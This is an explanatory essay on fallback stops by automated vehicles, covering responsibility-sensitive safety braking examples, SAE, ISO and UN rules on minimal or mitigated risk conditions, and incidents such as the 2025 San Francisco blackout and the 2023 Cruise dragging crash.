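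The rear driver must keep the gap and brake when it becomes unsafe, while the front driver only has to avoid braking harder than b_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the front car doesn't have to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind. Their method considers one pair of vehicles at a time and then applies the strictest limit, which works only if the duties never conflict. If the front car had to speed up for the driver behind, it might also have to brake for the driver in front at the same time.

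A further rule softens this division by requiring a car to take evasive action when someone else responds improperly, if it can do so without causing another crash. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a page on the company's website, gives the example of veering into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings.

The rule is less helpful when a car is braking and the driver behind hasn't reacted yet. To count as an escape, a manoeuvre has to avoid a collision, assuming the other car keeps its present acceleration, and end with the two cars a safe distance apart. A follower who hasn't touched the brakes is therefore assumed to continue at full speed. Braking more gently wouldn't qualify, even if it would give a real driver enough time to stop.

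### A car following at 15 m/s

Suppose the car from the earlier worked example is travelling at 15 m/s with another car behind it at the same speed. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

If the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 18.75 m. The follower covers 15 m before reacting and another 18.75 m while braking, so the gap has to be at least 15 m.

If the lead car brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 37.5 m to stop, but the follower needs a gap of only 3 m. The gap shrinks by 1.5 m during the follower's reaction time and by another 1.5 m over the next second. By then both cars are travelling at 9 m/s, and after that the follower is slower.

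The formula from responsibility-sensitive safety gives a minimum following distance of zero in this second case. It compares where the cars stop, but here they come closest while both are still moving. The proof avoids the problem by assuming the follower brakes less hard than the leader.

The table leaves out the lead car's planning time.

| Lead car's braking | Clear road it needs ahead | Gap the follower needs |
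|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 37.5 m | 3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 28.1 m | 6 m |
| 5 m/s² | 22.5 m | 11.25 m |
| 6 m/s² | 18.75 m | 15 m |
| 8 m/s² | 14.1 m | 19.7 m |

Harder braking protects people in front of the lead car but increases the risk to those behind it. Sometimes gentler braking can protect both. If a pedestrian is standing 30 m ahead and the following car is 10 m behind, braking at 4 m/s² stops the lead car in time and the following car doesn't hit it. A fallback that always brakes at 6 m/s² also spares the pedestrian, but the following car hits the lead car at a relative speed of 6 m/s. If the pedestrian is only 20 m ahead, the lead car has to brake at more than 5.6 m/s², and no braking rate protects both.

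When the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², who has failed depends on the definition. A follower who starts 13 m behind hits it at 4.9 m/s, just after it has stopped. One who starts 10 m behind hits it slightly earlier, while the lead car is still moving at 2 m/s.

| Definition | Follower starts 13 m behind | Follower starts 10 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | Lead car meets it | Lead car fails it |
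| Not at fault | Lead car meets it | Lead car fails it |
| Passive friendly safety | Lead car fails it | Lead car fails it |
| Passive orientation safety, with sensors facing forwards | Lead car meets it | Lead car meets it |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety, with b_f of at least 6 m/s² | Follower is responsible | Follower is responsible |

The lead car meets the first two definitions with the 13 m follower but not with the closer one, although it braked the same way both times. The only difference is whether it had finished stopping. That is a reasonable way to test whether a robot ran into someone, but a poor way to test whether its stop put someone in danger.

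### What crash records can show

These proofs don't show how often drivers hit a driverless car from behind, or how often a fallback causes these crashes. Crash records can help, but the share of a fleet's crashes in which the driverless car was hit from behind is a misleading measure.

In an invented example, human drivers on certain streets have 60 crashes over ten million kilometres, and in 15 of these another vehicle hits them from behind. A driverless fleet covering the same distance has 20 crashes, 12 of them from behind. The fleet is hit from behind less often than the human drivers, but these crashes make up 60% of its total, compared with 25% of theirs. A fleet that seldom hits anyone will have a high share of rear-end strikes even if its braking puts the people following it at no greater risk.

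Comparing rates per kilometre avoids this mistake, but the comparison is fair only if the vehicles drive on similar streets, at similar speeds and at similar times of day. A fleet that drives mostly in city traffic stops more often than the average car, so it is more exposed to being hit. Reporting can also differ, because a company may record a slight bump that two private drivers would settle without reporting.

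A higher rate of rear-end crashes would still not show that fallbacks were responsible. Investigators would also need to know how hard the car braked, how close the follower was, and whether the car stopped for a red light, for a real hazard, or because its planner had run out of time. Counts of rear-end crashes may also leave out a motorcyclist who swerves and falls without touching the car.

Deaths are too rare to settle the question quickly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a fatal crash.

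### How far impossibility justifies the line

Defenders of these definitions can rightly reply that no machine can guarantee safety against everything other people might do, so some division of responsibility is unavoidable. A rule that demanded such a guarantee would keep cars parked or make them drive so cautiously that they blocked the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that traffic couldn't flow normally if drivers had to allow for a front car that could stop instantly. In their model, the follower in the example would then need a gap of 33.75 m instead of 15 m. They want regulators to set the braking limits and response times, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others.

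It also makes sense to give the follower most of the responsibility for the gap, because the follower chooses it and the car in front can't create more room behind itself when it needs to stop.

Another defence is that the rules would prevent collisions if everyone followed them. Bouraine and colleagues argue this for passive safety, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a version of it for their model, responsibility-sensitive safety. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts that model to assist human drivers, claims more cautiously that crashes caused by driving decisions would become rare. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the model's safety conditions are optimal. But people do follow too closely, and a result that assumes everyone complies doesn't determine what a machine should do when it can see that someone behind it is too close to stop.

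A planner can't guarantee that no collision will happen, but it can guarantee more than passive safety, because Mitsch and colleagues also proved passive friendly safety. Keeping an extra 33.75 m of clearance is hard for a car in traffic, but extra clearance would be much easier for a slow delivery robot. Among pedestrians who walk at up to 1.5 m/s, react within a second and slow down at 1.5 m/s², the robot would need only an extra 2.25 m. For such a robot, it is hard to see why stopping in someone's path should count as safe.

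Other limits on the planner's responsibility exist more for engineering convenience than because protection is impossible, and they leave people behind the car or robot at risk. The front car has no basic duty to a fast follower because such a duty would complicate the proof. Under passive orientation safety, a designer who leaves off the rear sensors also removes the robot's responsibility for what they would have detected.

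The case for blaming the follower is also weaker when the stop is a fallback. A driver who brakes for a child has no better option, and people behind should be ready for that, but a car that brakes because its planner missed a deadline may be on a clear road. The follower controls the gap, but the braking car's makers control how often it stops for no outside reason and how hard it brakes when it does. Responsibility-sensitive safety uses the same limit on the front car's braking in both cases. A rear-end crash can also injure people who control neither the gap nor the braking, such as a passenger in the following car.

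## What must an automated car do when it cannot continue its trip?

Standards bodies and regulators have written rules for how a driverless car should stop when it cannot continue its trip. These rules cover who carries out the fallback, how hard the car may brake and, to a lesser extent, where it may stop.

### Who carries out the fallback

SAE's standard J3016 sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. Levels 3 to 5 use an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on.

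| Level | Where the ADS can drive | Who has to carry out the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Within its operational design domain | A "fallback-ready user", who takes over when the ADS asks |
| 4 | Within its operational design domain | The ADS |
| 5 | Wherever a human could reasonably drive | The ADS |

The fallback ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE defined this in 2021 as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue, and ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) reprints the definition. The earlier wording in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, required only a "condition" that reduced the risk, and did not specify whether the car had to stop.

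Neither wording specifies a place or a level of risk. A car stopped in a hospital car park or in the middle lane of a motorway can be in a minimal risk condition if stopping there made a crash less likely than driving on.

If the person in a Level 3 car doesn't respond, perhaps because they have fallen asleep, the ADS may stop the car itself, though SAE doesn't expect it to do this as well as a Level 4 system would. SAE also describes a last resort called a failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle stops in its path without the ADS. This applies when a Level 3 user has failed to respond for a long time, or when a failure is so severe that the ADS can no longer control the car.

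### A standard for stopping

ISO 23793-1, published in July 2024, covers the minimal risk manoeuvre for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. This manoeuvre is the driving that takes a car from the trigger to the minimal risk condition. ISO's examples of triggers are a failure, an approaching exit from the operational design domain and, at Level 3, a user who doesn't take over when asked.

ISO divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The two simplest are lane stops. In a straight stop the car essentially just brakes, while in an in-lane stop it also steers to stay in its lane.

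On a bend, a car that brakes without steering can leave its lane. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² takes 37.5 m to stop. If it doesn't steer on a curve with a radius of 200 m, it ends up about 3.5 m to the side of its lane's path, roughly a full lane's width, which could put it in front of oncoming traffic.

The ADS must choose the type of manoeuvre that best suits the state of the car and the traffic around it, and it can change type partway through. ISO calls for the car to stop in the "safest achievable way" rather than as fast as possible, so the manoeuvre is not a sudden hard brake. The car may break traffic rules if this lowers the risk, for example by stopping where stopping is illegal. Its ordinary collision avoidance keeps running during the manoeuvre, so the car can still brake hard for a pedestrian.

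ISO sets detailed requirements only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop. They cover speed, detection, braking, steering and the car's final position. ISO also specifies test procedures, including one for a human taking over during the manoeuvre. Stopping on the shoulder is usually safer for the traffic behind, but this part of the standard has no performance requirements for it.

The standard also does not cover when a manoeuvre should start. ISO explains in the standard's abstract that too many different cases can trigger one, and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. A car could carry out every stop exactly as ISO requires and still stop far more often than it needs to, causing problems for the people behind it.

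The ISO standard may not cover planner timeouts at all. It reserves the minimal risk manoeuvre for an ADS that cannot continue driving, and once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS may not return to normal operation by itself. A temporary stop within the operational design domain counts as ordinary driving. Emam and Gerdts's simulated car slowed whenever its main planner failed and then drove on, so it would probably never have performed a minimal risk manoeuvre as ISO defines it. A car that brakes hard for a second because its planner missed a deadline probably wouldn't be performing one either. ISO's rule against sudden braking applies only during a minimal risk manoeuvre, even though the driver behind faces the same danger either way.

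### Attainable and expected conditions

ISO's word "achievable" raises a problem that Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, had already found in J3016. In a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith objects that SAE lets the condition vary with the failure. If the condition is only the best state that a damaged or badly designed ADS can reach, every ADS reaches it.

That reading would remove the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 4 system reliably reaches a minimal risk condition without human help. Under this reading, a system that can only stop in its current lane would qualify as Level 4, because stopping there would be its minimal risk condition and it would reach it every time. But a car that stops in its lane when the driver doesn't respond has long been the standard example of Level 3.

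Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given the limits of its ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected condition is the state the car should reach given the same limits, except those of the ADS. He illustrates the difference with three Level 4 cars that all stop in an active lane, switch on their hazard lights and call for help.

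| What happened | Expected condition | Did the ADS fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft broke in heavy traffic | Stopped in the lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocked a narrow road | Stopped in the lane | No |
| The car hit a deer and lost the sensors it needed to check the way to the shoulder | Stopped on the shoulder | Yes |

After the deer strike, the car still runs and the shoulder is still available, so only the damage to the ADS prevents the car from leaving the lane. Smith wants people to call this a failure, though he doesn't conclude that the designers were necessarily at fault, since engineers accept that any system will occasionally fail. A human driver blinded by a deer might also stop in the lane, but engineers can give an ADS spare sensors.

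Under his proposal, a car that can't complete its trip should at least stop outside active lanes, unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. A manufacturer couldn't lower this minimum by leaving out a backup power supply. If the main supply then failed, the ADS would still be expected to meet the same minimum, and it would fail to do so.

Smith admits that the line between an ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, the device that applies the brakes, could belong to either. Its failure lowers what the car has to achieve only if the actuator counts as part of the vehicle rather than the ADS.

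Smith doesn't discuss planners that run out of time, but his distinction clearly covers them, because a timeout damages neither the car nor the road. If the car could reach a shoulder but stops in its lane because it didn't compute a route there in time, the ADS has failed, although a loose reading of "safest achievable" would excuse the stop.

The minimum fallback works best on roads with shoulders, which many city streets lack. ISO's definition of a shoulder says it is for vehicles in trouble and for emergency vehicles getting past congestion. Even where there is a shoulder, a broken-down car stopped on it may block emergency vehicles.

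The right end state also depends on the kind of vehicle. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *minimal risk condition* suggests that a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might stop at once.

### The numbers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It is far more specific than SAE's definitions:

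1. The system asks the driver to take over, and continues to drive in the meantime.
2. If the driver hasn't responded after four seconds, the warning has to have escalated.
3. The system may start to stop the car no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless a severe failure makes it necessary to start at once.
4. The car slows down in its lane with its hazard lights on, and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

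The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h, or about 36 m/s. At that speed the car travels 361 m during the ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it stops more than half a kilometre from where it first signalled the driver to take over.

The braking limit greatly reduces the gap that the driver immediately behind needs to avoid a collision. Suppose that driver is also travelling at 130 km/h, reacts within one second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car also braked at 6 m/s², the follower would need a gap of 36 m. At 4 m/s² the follower needs only 6 m, the same as at 15 m/s in the earlier table.

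Regulation 157 protects other drivers better while the automated car is braking than after it has stopped. Gentle braking does not help drivers who arrive later and find a stationary car in a motorway lane. With the same reaction time and braking, a driver at 130 km/h needs about 145 m to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, the driver must change lanes to avoid hitting it.

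### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, adopted rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international regulation for such systems. The rules come in two forms because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States.

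After the vote, members of the 1958 agreement still have six months to object before Regulation 185 can take effect. That period began on 30 July 2026, when the United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it will be adopted under the treaty and take effect around the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it yet.

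The global regulation is not directly binding. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, each member of the 1998 agreement should start its own process for adopting all or part of the rules into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so must notify WP.29 and explain why.

Both texts rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Japan's representative told WP.29 that they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars on the road than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations and summarises their working papers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Auditors will check the safety management, and manufacturers have to show that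 their test environments are credible (UN News, 2026).

The rules distinguish systems that need a person to take over from systems that don't, which roughly matches the line between Level 3 and Levels 4 and 5. If a system needs a person to take over and nobody is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

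The term "mitigated risk condition" replaces "minimal risk condition", and the drafters seem to have left no public explanation for the change. GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020) records that UN experts had earlier preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best available solutions. In May 2026 the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", an edit that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists without a reason. They may have chosen "mitigated" because it means only that the car has reduced the risk, whereas "minimal" suggests that no safer state was available.

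According to a proposed explanation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

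This guidance is still a draft. In September 2026 the working party responsible for it asked for WP.29 to consider the text in November and possibly adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The document explains the rules without adding obligations, so even if it is adopted, manufacturers will not have to treat its list of end states as a ranking. An earlier draft explained more about fallbacks, but experts recommended dropping that passage. They had not fully explored how fallbacks would differ between cars with and without a person ready to take over, GlobalAutoRegs reports, and left the question to the next round of work, which is due to produce final drafts by January 2029.

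Smith's objection therefore applies to the UN rules too, though with less force. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, quotes a general requirement in the draft that an ADS drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". A regulator could use this as a minimum standard for fallbacks, since careful drivers don't stop in a live lane when they can reach the shoulder. The Alliance objects that nobody has defined how to measure such a driver. This is a fair point about fallbacks, because the comparison doesn't specify whether the imaginary driver has also lost the sensors that the car has lost, and Smith's deer example depends on that question.

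The Alliance also criticises a draft rule that would require a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. It notes that help can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. Staying put preserves the scene and avoids driving a damaged car, but other road users have to get round it until help arrives.

### Whose risk each definition counts

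The definitions also differ in which harms they cover and whom they name.

| Text | Harm it covers | People it names |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | A crash | Nobody in particular |
| ISO 23793-1, statement of purpose | Threats to safety | Passengers and other road users |
| BSI's 2023 definition | A collision "or other loss" | Nobody in particular |
| UN rules of 2026, general driving duties in the draft | Collisions and unreasonable disruption to traffic | Other traffic, including priority vehicles |
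| German Road Traffic Act, section 1d | Threats to road safety | Other road users and third parties |

The oldest UN wording was narrower than any of these. GlobalAutoRegs' *ACSF* records a working group's definition of the manoeuvre as a response that ensures "vehicle safety" when the driver doesn't take over.

A car that stops in its lane may delay an ambulance. SAE's definition doesn't count this delay because there has been no crash. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) could count it as "other loss", but that phrase is vague enough to include almost anything. Section 1d requires the greatest possible road safety for third parties. The waiting patient is a third party, but it is doubtful whether late treatment is a matter of road safety.

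The UN drafters dealt with such cases through separate duties. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, says the draft requires an ADS to react appropriately to priority vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. These duties cover the ambulance more directly than any definition of the end state does. A manufacturer could still argue that a disruption was not "unreasonable" because a fallback made it necessary.

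What the car should do can depend on which harms are counted. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles*, a guide for developers and regulators, treats the manoeuvre and the stopped state as one event and recommends the combination with the lowest overall risk. The numbers in this invented example are serious collisions per 10,000 fallbacks.

| Choice | While moving | After stopping | Total |
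|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Move to the shoulder with all sensors working | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Move to the shoulder with damaged side sensors | 8 | 1 | 9 |

A car with working sensors should go to the shoulder. A car with damaged side sensors should stay in its lane, because 6 is less than 9.

Suppose that 4 in every 10,000 lane stops also delay an ambulance long enough to seriously harm a patient, and that stops on the shoulder never do. If the designer gives this harm the same weight as a serious collision, the lane stop's total rises to 10 in 10,000, and the damaged car should try to reach the shoulder. That would protect the patient but put the car's own passengers and the drivers in the next lane at greater risk. A designer who follows SAE's definition would not make this comparison, because the patient's harm isn't a crash.

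### Stops that nobody has to report

Regulators need to know where cars stop to judge these trade-offs. The UN rules require manufacturers to report certain events, including an ADS's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. In April 2026, SAE pointed out a limit to this duty when it proposed new wording for the reporting annex. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the draft did not require a report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other road users occurred during it. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place.

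WP.29's working party made further changes to the draft before the June vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes to the fallback requirements and to data recording but no duty to report unsafe stopping places, so the draft probably still lacks one.

The problem Smith identified widens this gap. If any stable stop counts as a mitigated risk condition, a car that stops just beyond a blind bend has succeeded, and its manufacturer has no failure to report. Other reporting duties would cover some of the consequences. The Alliance describes thresholds in the draft for injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow, and objects that they are too broad. If a motorcyclist swerved round the stopped car and stayed upright, the incident would meet neither threshold.

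Consumer Reports asked the US road-safety agency to go further in any American version. It wants crash and incident reports to include whether the car left its operational design domain, whether a system failed, whether the car asked a person to take over or began moving to a minimal risk condition, and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants manufacturers to report the miles their systems drive, because incident counts are hard to interpret without mileage. The list still omits where the car stopped and whom it obstructed.

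## Who has borne the cost when driverless cars stopped in the road?

California requires robotaxi companies to report long stops to the state, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, claims confidentiality for its reports. The public therefore learns who was delayed mainly when many cars stop at once or someone films a stopped car. The most detailed record comes from one Saturday in San Francisco.

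### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, as Fortune (2025) reported. The outage knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city.

A blog post that the company published three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission by Waymo (2026) explain how its cars deal with a dark traffic light:

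1. The car treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns.
2. If it isn't sure that it should go, it asks a member of Waymo's remote assistance staff to confirm.
3. It waits where it is until somebody answers.

When a car had low confidence, it asked for confirmation and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages because the answer usually came quickly. Waymo's account includes no time limit after which a car would stop waiting and do something else.

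The timeline below combines Waymo's filing, the city's reply (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026), and text messages that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit reprinted in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars cross dark junctions without notable trouble. |
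| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the burning substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to bring some cars back because its own depots have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down. |
| After 5:14 p.m. | A disabled Waymo stops an ambulance on its way to a call. |
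| 5:43 p.m. | City dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue, near a fire. |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a fire engine blocked on Grant Avenue. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo stops offering rides and speeds up its efforts to park or recall its cars. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of Waymo problems than at any other time that day. |
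| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear. |

The backlog doesn't explain the first blocking car, which the fire crew met more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Waymo says dark junctions were causing its cars no notable trouble at that time. The city's records don't include a reason why the car stopped. It may have been reacting to the fire scene rather than to a traffic light.

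The cause of the late replies is also in some doubt. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. But a company spokesperson had earlier said that poor local connectivity was also to blame, according to a San Francisco Standard article that LightSource reposted. The difference matters because more staff would have shortened the queue but could not have helped a car with no signal.

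William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blames people's reluctance to trust the cars. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, he told reporters that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had insisted on one. His argument is reasonable for the cars that lost contact, but less convincing for those waiting in the queue for confirmation, because Waymo describes the confirmations as its own precaution.

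### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo was quick to report in the blog post that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the number of failures took longer to come out. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative conceded at a regulatory hearing on 9 January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but withheld the total as a trade secret.

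Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily released the figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", the state's term for stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

That is nearly two long stops per car. Even if each stop lasted only the two-minute minimum, the cars stood still for more than 53 hours in total. Waymo points out that the count includes stops away from dark signals, such as in traffic jams or behind another stationary vehicle, and that only a review of each stop could confirm that the car needed help. Its cars also crossed more than four dark signals for every long stop, so they usually got through dark junctions.

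The 96% figure offers limited reassurance because it doesn't measure how long the stops lasted. If a car blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off, its stop would count as having resolved itself. At a San Francisco Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

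SFCTA describes 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, which fits Waymo's filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. CBS News reported this widely repeated number incorrectly, as cases of cars stopped in intersections while waiting for instructions. Waymo's retrievals include cars parked out of the way of traffic and exclude cars that blocked an intersection and later drove away. The number of cars that blocked intersections is therefore unknown and could be well above 63.

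CBS News reported that Waymo told the supervisors it has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The Voice of San Francisco describes the 70 as all of the company's remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Either way, a few dozen people were handling requests from hundreds of cars in San Francisco, as well as from cars in other cities.

### Who paid that evening

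City officials found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They excluded general complaints that gave no location and counted multiple calls about the same car as one incident.

Three of the incidents delayed the fire department, which also runs ambulances. The most serious delay was to an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's emergency hotline about the stalled car at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when somebody would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA doesn't give the patient's condition or outcome, so its account doesn't show whether the delay caused medical harm.

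The Grant Avenue fire is a milder case than the mayor's text suggests. The first fire crew had arrived within four minutes, and the Waymo blocked an additional crew. It is unclear for how long, but a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo at 5:53 p.m., ten minutes after the first call.

Seven of the 42 reports concerned Waymos that stalled in front of the city's public transport (Muni) vehicles. One Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes, presumably along with everyone on board. Fortune reported that other drivers had to swerve around cars that had stopped in the middle of junctions.

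Emergency dispatchers also lost time to the stopped cars. On the day of the blackout, they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The emergency line received 3,978 calls that day, compared with the usual 2,785. The hotline had failed before, although Waymo has described the blackout as a novel challenge. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

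Firefighters and police officers lost time too. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which emergency crews recorded that they had moved stalled cars themselves, while Waymo said it knew of two. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the supervisors that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo.

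Passengers lost time when the cars stopped, but they may also have been safer. One of them, an engineer named Riva, told TTNews he had stayed in his stopped car for a couple of minutes and tried to reach customer support. He thought the car was confused by the many people crossing the street without working traffic lights. If he was right, waiting spared those pedestrians a risk, at least at first. The city's filing lists delays but no collisions, and nobody can tell how many collisions there would have been if the cars had driven on instead of stopping.

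Waymo also made a choice that favoured its passengers. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the supervisors that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause service because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. As a result, more cars stayed in the affected streets for longer, and many of the people who bore the consequences had not ordered a ride.

### An ambulance in Austin

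On 1 March 2026, a Waymo got in the way of an ambulance heading to a deadly shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. In the video described in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the car inches forward without clearing the road. A police officer appears to talk to the company through the car's external speaker, then gets in and drives it away.

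Waymo said that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that the officer had helped. The video is consistent with this account, since a car can block a street partway through a U-turn. Neither shows whether the car was short of time, waiting for remote staff, or unable to determine what the ambulance crew needed.

Robert Luckritz, the chief of the local emergency medical service, said that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the incident had affected any patient's outcome. He was well placed to judge and had no obvious reason to protect Waymo, since he was already raising his concerns with the company. The 57-second response suggests that the delay did no harm because other crews were already there. If the only ambulance had been blocked, the outcome might have been different.

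### When moving out of the way did the harm

An earlier case in San Francisco shows the danger of requiring a driverless car in difficulty to always get off the road, even though a car stalled in a junction seems to support that rule.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

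Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published both in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side collision, so it did. An attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and looked before moving again.

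After the collision, the car fell back on the kind of manoeuvre that the standards usually prefer to stopping in a lane. If the car had only scraped a door, this would have made sense, because it would have cleared the lane for the traffic behind. Here it spared that traffic a short wait but harmed the person under the car. The draft UN rule against driving on after a collision would have prevented this.

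The Cruise case also shows the risk of relying on company records, because Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits within the month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024.

### Late answers and misread scenes

Late answers and misread scenes need different remedies, even though they can look the same to a bystander. During the blackout, many cars had registered uncertainty and were waiting for help, so a quicker reply would have released them. The Cruise car had already selected an action based on a wrong estimate of where the woman was, and more computing time would have helped only if it had corrected that estimate.

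NHTSA did not make this distinction when it wrote to the developers of driverless systems in a letter dated 8 July 2026. Its public statement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, announced a "call to action" over interference with emergency crews. The letter describes a "clear pattern" with three kinds of incident: cars that drove into active emergency scenes, cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, and cars that failed to recognise or respond to signs such as flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The first and third kinds are mostly misreadings, while the second could be either.

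In the letter, NHTSA called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that is not capable enough even though nothing in it is broken. It also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews can face fines or jail. The agency asked to meet every developer by the end of the month. It did not say how many incidents had occurred, name any company or compare driverless cars with human drivers, so the letter is good evidence of the regulator's concern but not of how often these obstructions occur.

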